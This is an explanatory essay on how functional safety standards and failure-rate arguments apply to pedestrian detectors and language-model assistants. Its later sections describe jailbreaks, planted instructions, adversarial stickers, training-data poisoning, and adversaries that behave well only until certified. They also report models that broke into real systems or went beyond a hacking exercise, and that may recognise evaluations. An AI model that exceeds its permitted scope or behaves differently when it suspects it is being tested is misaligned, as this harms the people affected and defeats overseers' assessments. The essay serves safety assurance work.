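From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and makes protection of safety functions against attack a condition of selling a machine in the EU. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Where appropriate to the risks, control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that would lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its safety software, whether legitimate or not.

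A gas compressor with an electronic overspeed trip would fall under these rules. If somebody raised the trip speed over a maintenance link, the record would have to show the change, and the manufacturer would have to explain why the link was adequately protected. Guidance such as IEC TS 63074, which has a clause on protection against corruption, can help with that explanation.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital elements, including industrial controllers. It came into force in December 2024, and most of its requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also applies to products already on the market. The Act exempts cars and aircraft covered by their own approval rules.

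From December 2027, manufacturers of new products will also have to provide security updates, usually for at least five years, and keep them separate from changes to functions where technically feasible. This should ease the patch conflict, since an assessor can review a small correction faster than a new version with extra features. Under the Act, updates should generally be automatic, but its recitals make an exception for industrial environments where automatic updates could interfere with operations. The gas plant can therefore still test a patch before installing it. The 2026 draft amendment to EN IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the security standard that covers components, should help manufacturers show that they comply with the Act.

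Neither law sets a maximum frequency for successful attacks. A manufacturer has to justify its protection based on the risks, and a market inspector who disagrees will have no numerical limit to check that protection against.

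## Where learned software falls between the two kinds of failure

People wrote every rule in the gas plant's shutdown program, and an engineer who wants to change the 12 bar limit can find the line that sets it. Nobody knows how to write such rules for recognising a person in a picture, so car makers instead train a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on labelled pictures and adjusts the parameters until the network's answers mostly match the labels. Engineers call the trained network a model.

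A model's mistakes are systematic by the IEC's definition, because the model is fixed software that normally gives the same answer to the same picture. But the mistakes are scattered over the possible pictures, and no line of code contains them. Engineers measure them as an error rate, as they do for failures of relays and valves.

### A detector that misses one person in 1,000

Suppose a car brakes automatically when a model detects a person in its path. Its engineers test the model on 100,000 recorded encounters with pedestrians, and the model fails to detect 100 people.

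If these are systematic failures, the engineers have 100 defects to remove. The model misses the same person every time they play back the recording, even on a new chip, and every car of that type would miss that person too. The engineers can retrain the model with more pictures like the ones it missed, but this changes parameters throughout the model. It might then detect 80 of the 100 people and miss 60 others whom it used to detect. ISO and IEC warn in TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, that training data added to reduce one risk affects the measures against other risks. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

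The practices that IEC prescribes against systematic failures also work less well. A typical detector performs the same multiplications and additions on every picture, so a single test picture can run every statement in its code. Tracing the code to a requirement is also hard. The requirement is to detect all pedestrians, and TR 5469 uses the example of a person in a wheelchair to show how difficult it is to define who counts as a pedestrian. In practice, the training pictures take the place of a specification.

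If the misses are random failures, the model's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻³, the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. At that rate, if a million cars each meet one person in their path per year, the model will miss about 1,000 people a year.

The figure becomes misleading when engineers put it into formulas for random failures. Suppose the model misses a person in one of every 1,000 pictures, and the camera takes ten pictures before the car has to brake. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be 10⁻³⁰. But the ten pictures are almost the same, so a model that misses the person in the first will probably miss them in the rest. A second computer running the same model would miss them as well.

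The average also doesn't show which people the model misses. Suppose 1% of the people in the test use wheelchairs, and the model misses one in 20 of them but only one in 2,000 of everyone else. The overall miss rate is about one in 1,000. Outside a hospital where 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the miss rate would be about three times as high, whereas the uncertainty from counting only 100 misses is about 20% either way.

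ISO/IEC TR 5469 combines the two views. It accepts that many trained models are deterministic, but it lets developers measure the errors statistically and calculate a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood treated ordinary programs this way, and the same conditions for statistical evidence apply. TR 5469 also suggests including rare, dangerous events in the test data in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. If 20% of the people in the detector's test used wheelchairs, the weakness would show up quickly. The measured error rate would be about one in 100, and the engineers would have to adjust it for the actual share of wheelchair users before using it to predict misses on the road.

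### Technology classes

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software architecture techniques, and IEC advised against it at the higher SILs. The entry covers AI that corrects faults, not a model that performs the safety function itself. By 2024, the entry was under review.

The committee that wrote TR 5469 worked in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508, as Egawa and Mariani (2022) explained in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*. It sorted AI technology into three classes, which IEC uses in its 2025 draft of the third edition under the name "software technology classes":

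| Class | Meaning | Treatment in the draft of Part 1 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it | The standard applies |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction | The standard applies together with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 |
| III | No known methods are enough | A SIL can describe only the hardware that runs it |

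One product can contain components from several classes. The library that does the detector's multiplications is ordinary code and belongs in class I, while the model is more likely to be in class II or III. A simple model can be in class I if engineers set its few parameters by hand.

To put the detector in class II, its developers would need convincing additional methods. TR 5469 suggests checking that the test data cover every scenario from the hazard analysis, with all reasonable variations, and that the results stay stable when the inputs change slightly. It sets no numerical pass mark. Whether the detector belongs in class II or III therefore depends on whether an assessor finds the evidence good enough, so the developers can't use the classification to settle that question.

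TR 5469 also grades how a system uses AI. The highest usage level is for a model that can make decisions within a safety function, such as the detector that triggers the brakes. A model that only slows the car near schools, so that the emergency brake is needed less often, would be at a lower level. At the lowest level, the AI is isolated from the safety function, as in a system that recommends music. Existing safety methods are then enough even for class III, because engineers only have to show that the isolation works.

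The hardware rule for class III can produce a misleadingly good figure. Suppose the detector's chip has dangerous failures at a rate of 10 FIT, and they are undetectable during 8,000 hours of driving. The λT/2 formula gives an average chance of 0.004% that the chip has already failed when a person appears. The model misses 0.1% of people, 25 times that chance. A SIL for the chip would therefore cover only about 4% of the misses.

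IEC's draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear, because one clause lists all three classes without the condition that Part 1 attaches to class II. In its summary of the final draft of Part 1, IEC describes its changes on AI as a clarification of the scope with references to external guidance.

The most important external document, TS 22440, is still in preparation. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use together with functional safety standards. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The third edition of IEC 61508 is due in early 2027, so developers of class II software may have the standard before all the documents it relies on are available.

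### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a car failing to brake because its camera lens is cracked. But the car may also fail to brake because the sun is low and the camera sees only glare, although every part works as intended. The car industry published a separate standard for these cases, ISO 21448, in 2022. It covers "functional insufficiencies", such as a detector that performs poorly in some conditions, and the conditions that trigger them. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) places hardware, calibration and software faults in sensors under ISO 26262, and interference from the environment under ISO 21448. It also describes combinations of the two, such as a scratched lens that makes glare worse, which neither standard covers neatly.

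The gap between the standards comes partly from a starting assumption in ISO 26262. Werling and colleagues, who developed BMW's safety framework for driving in traffic jams, point out that the standard presumes the specification is safe and covers only deviations from it. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow down for potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction. Werling and colleagues also note that other industries treat the choice of a safe function as part of functional safety. IEC 61508, for example, counts the wrong closing time for the gas valve as a systematic fault.

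They also find that ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify, which is impossible for a detector. If a detector must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within a metre, more testing will always find cases where it fails, however much the engineers improve it.

ISO 21448 is more tolerant of remaining errors, because developers can set a limit on the risk from the whole car and show that the car stays within it. It is difficult to work out what this limit requires of the detector. Suppose the limit is one collision with a pedestrian in 100 million hours, and a car meets a person in its path once in 10,000 hours. The braking function may then miss one person in 10,000, so a detector that misses one in 1,000 is not good enough on its own. Werling and colleagues complain that ISO 21448 is vague about how to work out the detector's requirement for a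 real car, with many components and many kinds of scenario.

ISO's 2024 guidance on AI in vehicles, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning and shifts much of the attention from code to data and tools. According to Werling and colleagues, it assumes that somebody has already translated the limit for the car into error rates for the AI component. They say this has not happened for cars that drive without a supervising driver.

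### Whether an integrity level can describe a model

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security company Trail of Bits, argues that neither of functional safety's two approaches to failure applies to learned models. Khlaaf rejects failure rates because a model's failures are systematic. The usual answer to systematic failures is to use rigorous techniques, which assume that how people design and build a program determines what it does. The design of a learned model determines only how it learns, so careful design and coding do not show what it has learned.

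Khlaaf adds that many of the techniques, such as static analysis and formal verification, do not transfer to models, and that equivalents are missing or unfinished. Rigorous work on the surrounding software is still worthwhile. In one case Khlaaf cites, a coding error produced a NaN (not-a-number) value and caused uncontrolled acceleration.

The argument is strong against claiming SC 3 for the detector on the grounds that its developers followed the SC 3 practices. They could write perfect code, trace every requirement and still train the model on pictures with no wheelchairs. The argument is weaker against measured error rates. Khlaaf calls it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software through random failures, but the engineers measured the detector's misses without having to assume that they were random in the way a relay's failures are. Measurement does become infeasible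 at rates like 10⁻⁹ per hour. Khlaaf's other objection, that a rate does not reveal the design problems behind it, still holds, because the figure of one in 1,000 does not show whether the training pictures included wheelchairs.

Khlaaf proposes assessing a model within an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which it should work properly, rather than making general claims about it. Similarly, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Assessors would identify hazards within the domain and rate each by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf leaves open how to find the likelihood of a model's failures, so this approach also needs a number that is hard to get.

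Werling and colleagues keep integrity levels and the usual sequence of development, but treat perception errors as uncertainties to measure. They identify hazardous scenarios, use experiments, field data and expert knowledge to estimate how often each component fails in them, and combine these estimates in simulations to calculate a risk for the whole car. They then vary the inputs to see which uncertainties matter most. They apply largely the same statistics to learned and conventional components, taking extra care with models that fit their training data too closely.

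BMW used this framework to develop its system and get it approved. The approval shows that a regulator would accept the method, but not that the estimated risk was right, and the published examples use simplified numbers. The system also works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. This is the kind of narrow operational design domain that Khlaaf recommends, and it excludes most situations in which a detector would encounter pedestrians. The two sides therefore agree more about what developers should do than about whether the result should be called an integrity level.

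Another option is to argue directly from evidence about the model and its data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts such a method to software that learns by trial and error. In the paper's example, a simulated delivery vehicle must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers build an argument in six stages, from setting the requirements to deployment, and explain why they consider the training data relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. For the detector, the completeness check could reveal the missing wheelchairs. The method structures the safety case but does not assign the model a SIL.

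### A simple monitor around the model

Developers can also leave the model without an integrity level and assign one to a simpler component instead. Egawa and Mariani list three arrangements from TR 5469: a conventional back-up that takes over when a monitor finds a problem, a supervisor that keeps the model's actions within safe limits, and several models that vote.

Werling and colleagues describe a supervisor for a car that keeps its lane while the driver watches the road. The driver could not control a sudden extreme turn of the steering wheel, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limit on the steering force is enough to meet it, and needs no camera. The model can still let the car drift gently out of the lane, but the driver can correct that, and a rate of perhaps one such failure in 1,000 hours can be checked in road tests.

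The pedestrian detector has no such easy limit. A supervisor that makes the car brake for every person has to know where the people are, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve. A supervisor could keep the car slow enough to stop for anything, but ISO/IEC TR 5469 points out that very strict limits remove the benefit of using a model.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor that checks the detector's output for consistency. Their rule is that while an object the detector has classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must report it with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Software turned the rule into a small program that used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector. They tested the monitor in a driving simulator with 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones that included rain, fog, glare and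 people half hidden behind street furniture.

The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these violations. In one scenario, glare caused a model that had been tracking a pedestrian to miss them for 12 frames in a row. The monitor flagged the nearby person's disappearance from the tracking.

In the two cases that the monitor missed, the model had confidently labelled a person as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never receive the label "statue". But a monitor on the road cannot check that rule, because checking it requires knowing which objects are real pedestrians. The rule is useful only in tests, where the engineers have that information.

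With only 31 failures in the sample, the monitor's true detection rate could be as low as about 80%. It gave no false alarms in the 100 ordinary scenarios, but Yang and Wang calculate that, with so few scenarios, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. If a car met one such scenario on each trip, it could make an unnecessary emergency stop as often as every 28 trips. Still, the monitor is short enough for engineers to inspect and verify as ordinary software, so it could achieve an integrity level in the usual way. But that verification cannot show whether the monitor's rule covers every dangerous mistake the model can make.

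### Malicious inputs

ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. The first kind breaks the software that runs the model, for example by overflowing its memory. TR 5469 refers readers to existing security standards for these inputs. The second kind, called adversarial examples, leaves the software working properly but makes the model give a wrong answer. These inputs contain small, carefully calculated changes that people may not notice. Researchers have produced the effect with stickers on physical objects, so an attacker may not need access to a car's computers.

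If somebody finds a pattern that makes the detector overlook whoever is wearing it, the model may miss that person almost every time, even though its measured miss rate is still one in 1,000. A second model may not help, because adversarial examples often work on several models. Attackers can also alter the training data so that the model behaves normally in tests and fails only when a particular pattern appears.

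TR 5469 covers some defences against attacks on a model, including training it on adversarial examples and filtering its inputs, and cites cases where these defences failed. ISO and IEC limit the report to keeping a system safe when such a threat is present, so it does not cover how to control the malicious action. They also note that properties that make a model resistant to attack can conflict with those that make it safe. For example, a model trained to ignore small changes in a picture might also ignore a small, distant person.

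Other documents add little so far. According to BSI, the TS 22440 series will include general considerations on how security threats affect an AI system's safety. Egawa and Mariani list a planned annex on safety and cybersecurity for AI in ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving. Khlaaf recommends treating threats as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment, because security methods protect the model from its surroundings and, used alone, may miss harm the model does to them.

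The choice of monitor also matters here. A limit on steering force works regardless of what the model detects, so a sticker cannot defeat it. Yang and Wang's monitor works only if the model has recognised the pedestrian at some point, so it has nothing to check if a pattern prevents the model from ever doing so.

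## Failure-rate arguments in safety cases for AI

The pedestrian detector does one job on roads that its engineers can describe, whereas a large language model writes text in reply to almost any request. The same assistant may draft a letter, work out a drug dose for a nurse and correct a program. Its developer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two of the leading developers, include safety cases in their safety frameworks, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

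Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers 100 million requests a day, and it worries that the assistant may give a nurse a dose ten times too high or tell a would-be poisoner how to make a toxic gas. The company has trained the assistant to refuse requests like the poisoner's, so the poisoner needs a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get round the refusal. The wrong dose would be an accident, and the gas recipe would be the result of an attack. A failure-rate argument would be that the assistant is safe because both failures are rare enough.

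### A clean test run

The company could draw 10,000 prompts at random from its traffic and check the assistant's answers. If it finds no dangerous ones, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the rate of dangerous answers, with 95% confidence. At 100 million requests a day, that rate would produce 30,000 dangerous answers daily. The true rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

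To lower the limit to one dangerous answer a day, the company would need to check 300 million answers and find none dangerous. The assistant gives that many answers in three days, but a person who checked one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 2,500 years. In practice another model would do most of the checking, and if it made the same mistake about a drug as the assistant, it would pass every wrong dose that resulted.

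Large searches can also miss failures by leaving out the records that contain them. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records for cases in which a model had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had connected some tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three incidents but left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

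Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The models had not become 2,500 times safer between the two scans. The rates differ because the larger collection included training records and many tests unrelated to hacking, and the first stage of the scan flagged only about 2% of it for signs of internet access. The company with the assistant also has to choose what to count. If the assistant gives one wrong dose in 100 million requests, but only 10,000 of those requests concern doses, the failure rate for nurses asking about doses is one in 10,000.

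A random sample also represents only past traffic. If another firm connects the assistant to a hospital's ordering system and 0.1% of requests are then of an untested kind, the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.13%. As with Khlaaf's operational design domains, a claim about dose questions from hospitals would be much easier to support than one about the whole assistant.

### Accuracy and consistency

A language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong answer another. Unlike the assistant, the pedestrian detector misses the same person every time it processes the same recording.

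In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models answer prompts that people find easy. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants. One task, for example, was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and related variants, the five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient score and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

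Nobody is trying to cause these errors, so a rate describes them well, but the rate has to match the use. The single-try figure suits a nurse who asks one question. If a program asks the assistant 20 questions in a row and needs every answer to be right, 97% accuracy on each question gives a 54% chance of success, assuming that the errors are independent (0.97²⁰). Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so their figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions. Pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which makes the results a poor guide to questions about doses.

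Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents, meaning that the models took actions such as changing a database. They used two benchmarks and scored the models on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For each task they ran the agent several times, measured its success rate p, and scored its consistency as (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. Both are 80% accurate, but users can learn which tasks not to give the second agent.

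Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved much less than accuracy did. They kept safety out of the overall reliability score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their safety formula shows the problem:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations

An agent that causes a catastrophe (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) in 4% of them. The study therefore treats any decline in safety as a separate constraint. It excluded adversarial attacks, so even a perfect score would give the company no evidence about poisoning attacks.

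For comparison, they cite SIL 4 as requiring a probability of dangerous failure below 10⁻⁵, though that is the strict end of the SIL 4 band. A benchmark of 300 tasks with no failures supports only a failure probability of 10⁻², the weakest that counts as SIL 2.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from sampled outputs

Because a model picks its words at random, a prompt that it refuses today has some small probability of succeeding on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. It is more informative than a single refusal, because two prompts that both failed in testing may have very different success rates, such as one in a hundred and one in a billion.

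Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of prompts will contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability grows predictably with the number of prompts. If p(n) is the highest elicitation probability expected among n prompts, then −log p(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

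Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts asking for the gas recipe. About one in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ or more, and about one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴ or more. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the company can extend the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Worst elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
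| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7% | forecast |

The researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tried the method on four Anthropic models. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

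Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. The researchers then ran a more realistic test of the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and searching them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

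These forecasts make much better use of 1,000 prompts than counting refusals would, but they are still rough. The forecast of 1.7% could easily be 17%, and a factor of ten separates one SIL from the next. Each forecast also depends on which ten prompts happened to rank highest.

Even if no single prompt is dangerous, a large number of them can be. If a poisoner sends a million different prompts, each with an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one succeeds is

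1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Jones and colleagues state that their extrapolation requires the prompts in use to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that their simulated adversaries did not adapt their prompts to the model's answers. They extrapolated by at most about a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a day of the assistant's traffic means extrapolating by a factor of 100,000.

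The method suits accidents better. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model its job, and asked how likely each was to make the model choose a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Nobody in this experiment was trying to cause the failure. However, a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act.

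### Multiplying the miss rates of filters

Developers rarely rely on refusals alone. Suppose the company adds one filter that reads each request and another that reads each answer, and each misses 1% of the attempts to get a gas recipe. Together they miss 0.01% if they fail independently, but 1% if every request that defeats one also defeats the other. With 10,000 such requests a day, they would let through one recipe a day in the first case and 100 in the second.

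Assuming that the two filters fail independently reduces the testing needed here as well. A few thousand harmful requests are enough to measure a miss rate of about 1% for each filter, and multiplying the two rates gives 0.01% for the pair. Supporting that figure by testing the pair directly takes 30,000 harmful requests, with none getting through.

The truth will often lie between the two extremes, because some requests are harder to recognise than others, just as some inputs caused several separately written programs to fail. Two filters that the same company trained on the same examples are likely to have trouble with the same disguised requests.

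Even a 1% failure rate is too optimistic for a determined poisoner, because it applies only to the mix of harmful requests that the testers used. Someone who has found a disguise that defeats both filters will use it every time, and nearly all of those requests will get through.

### Estimating an attacker's effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures time instead of a miss rate. Its hypothetical developer has an assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as somebody with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as more than two weeks of work.

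The developer hires a red team to try to get round the safeguards and gives it a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat. The team attacks the refusals and the filters together, so the developer doesn't have to multiply their miss rates. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. Banning accounts would keep interrupting this work, so the developer instead tells members when they would have been banned and adds the time it takes to get a new account, as measured by a separate team, to their time spent.

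An "uplift model" then turns the extra time into a change in risk. The expected harm per year is

a × D × (average chance that an attempt succeeds)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on how much time a novice puts in. With safeguards, a novice who wants r answers has to spend E(r) more time to reach the same chance of success:

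p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here Q is the number of useful requests the novice would make per day with an unprotected assistant.

Suppose a novice needs to make 600 requests to an AI assistant, at ten a day, for a 10% chance of success. Half of novices would persist for the 60 days this takes. The red team finds that getting round the safeguards for 600 requests takes another 60 days. Only one novice in ten would persist for 120 days. If four novices try each year, and nobody succeeds sooner, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year to 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04. If the expected number without the assistant is 0.02, the safeguards cut the assistant's contribution from 0.18 to 0.02.

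This formula also includes *a*, the value that nobody could supply for the gas vessel, and here it comes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it, say that some are false, and argue that a developer can choose conservative values for all of them.

The safety case also covers what happens if the safeguards fail. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak, which makes the assistant answer almost any request, appears while novices are at various stages of their attempts. With the example parameters, the risk takes three months to cross the developer's threshold. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, if necessary by restricting access, so it has time to act.

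Those three months depend on attempts being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month would be too long if a jailbreak let somebody cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave that problem open. The simulation also assumes that publishing the jailbreak does not attract more people. If attempts rose from four a year to twelve when the safeguards failed, expected successes in the example would go from 0.04 a year to 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the developer would have less time than it thought.

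### One jailbreak for every copy

Suppose that in ordinary traffic one request in a billion happens to produce the gas recipe, or one recipe every ten days. Then somebody finds a jailbreak that works half the time and posts it on a forum. If 10,000 people try it the next day, the assistant gives out 5,000 recipes, even though its weights, the parameters it learned in training, have not changed. The braking attack on the car became easier in the same way when somebody published a tool for it.

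The valves at the 500 gas plants seized at different times, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of the assistant is likely to work on all of them at once, including the copies inside other firms' products, because every copy has the same weights. Shared weights also help the company, because it can correct every copy at once. Clymer and colleagues imagine daily updates that train the assistant and its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks. A developer loses this advantage if it lets people download the weights, because nobody can recall those copies.

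A random sample of the company's traffic will contain few jailbreaks, and none invented later. A forecast from sampled outputs has the same gap, and Jones and colleagues list adaptive adversaries as a limitation of their forecast. The effort estimate accounts for new jailbreaks best because the red team keeps searching after release, reads jailbreak forums, and can buy jailbreaks on black markets. It is also the only one of these arguments that includes a response time.

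### Models that recognise a test

All of these estimates assume that the system behaves in use as it did in the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an adversary who waits until an AI system has passed its assessment before interfering with it. Singh compares this to the software in some cars that behaved properly during emissions tests and differently on the road. The adversary may be an outsider who controls what the system reads, so the model need not be deceptive.

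The proof is short. An assessor who wants to be useful has to certify harmless systems most of the time, say with a probability of at least 1 − γ. A system with a dormant adversary looks exactly like a harmless one during the assessment, so the assessor certifies it just as often. If the rate of harmful events is then v instead of the normal rate p, the expected number of extra events over H unchecked tasks is at least

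H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With 1,000 tasks, v = 0.9, p = 0.2 and γ = 5%, the formula gives 665. The formula does not include the size of the test. A stricter test only supports a stronger claim about behaviour during the test, and it can require many more trials. Singh calculates that an assessor would need about 22,942 trials on average to rule out a rate one percentage point above a reference of 45%, while the experiment had allocated 40.

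In simulations of robots working together, behaviour that switched on after certification led to commands that brought the robots too close together in 34 of 36 episodes. In a simulated banking task, an attacker planted instructions in data that an AI agent read, which caused an estimated 1.98 extra security violations in every four tasks after certification (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29).

The adversary does not need to know when certification happens. Singh gave a language model a hostile goal and unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. Its estimate of the probability that certification had already happened was 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterwards. With hints no better than coin flips, the estimates were 0.14 and 0.49. The experiment set the adversaries up to time their actions around certification, so the results show that such timing is possible, but not how often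 a model or an attacker would attempt it.

Continued monitoring helps. When the monitor could permanently withdraw certification, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the adversary knew the monitor's rule and could see its running score. However, the system carried out fewer tasks as a result.

Uncertainty about whether a model recognises a test has already made real results hard to interpret. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)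 reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is because the newer models were trained better or because they recognised the evaluation.

If a newer model took no such actions in 43 runs, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of about 7% on the rate of these actions. This limit would be valid if training explained the improvement, but it would apply only to evaluations if the models had recognised that they were being evaluated.

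A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. In the four earlier break-ins, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. A developer therefore can't assume that tests understate the risk and add a safety margin to correct for this.

### The case for numbers and the case for argument

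Calculating a failure rate is still useful. It can show that a system tested on 10,000 prompts, which sounds thorough, could still fail 30,000 times a day. The developer also has to state which requests it counted, who checked the answers and what it assumed about independence, so critics can challenge each of these. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none, but warn that very cautious estimates could raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly.

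For example, they claim in their safety case that the assistant behaves in the evaluation as it will in use. They support this by arguing that a model is unlikely to have hidden goals that include helping novices to cause harm, and that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second reason was a judgement about the models of 2025, so a reader who doubts it for the models of 2026 knows which claim to re-examine.

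Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that much of the research on safety cases for AI starts too late. They say researchers mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to release, and conclude that it is if the developer found nothing wrong. Aircraft, they argue, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For the gas recipe, a developer could change the training so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. A safety case should record such decisions from the system's first design to its withdrawal.

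A test run by itself is a weak basis for a safety case. But a record of careful development decisions cannot be used to determine the failure rate of the resulting system, just as following the SC 3 practices does not establish a failure rate for software. Developers who remove every page about toxic gases from the training data still need to test whether the model can work out a recipe from ordinary chemistry.

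One of the most detailed arguments so far is in Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026). The report covers three threats: automated research, chemical and biological weapons, and misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. An outside reader, in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, found the part on misalignment more formal than the other two.

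That part has eight main claims, with likelihoods given in words. One rates severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed as "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, two rated "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", about experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and the results of alignment tests. The conclusion is stronger than any of these four claims, which is reasonable only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests could undermine at least the test results and the good record of earlier models. The two filters had the same problem, but here there are no miss rates to multiply. Anthropic acknowledges, as one of the report's limitations, that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

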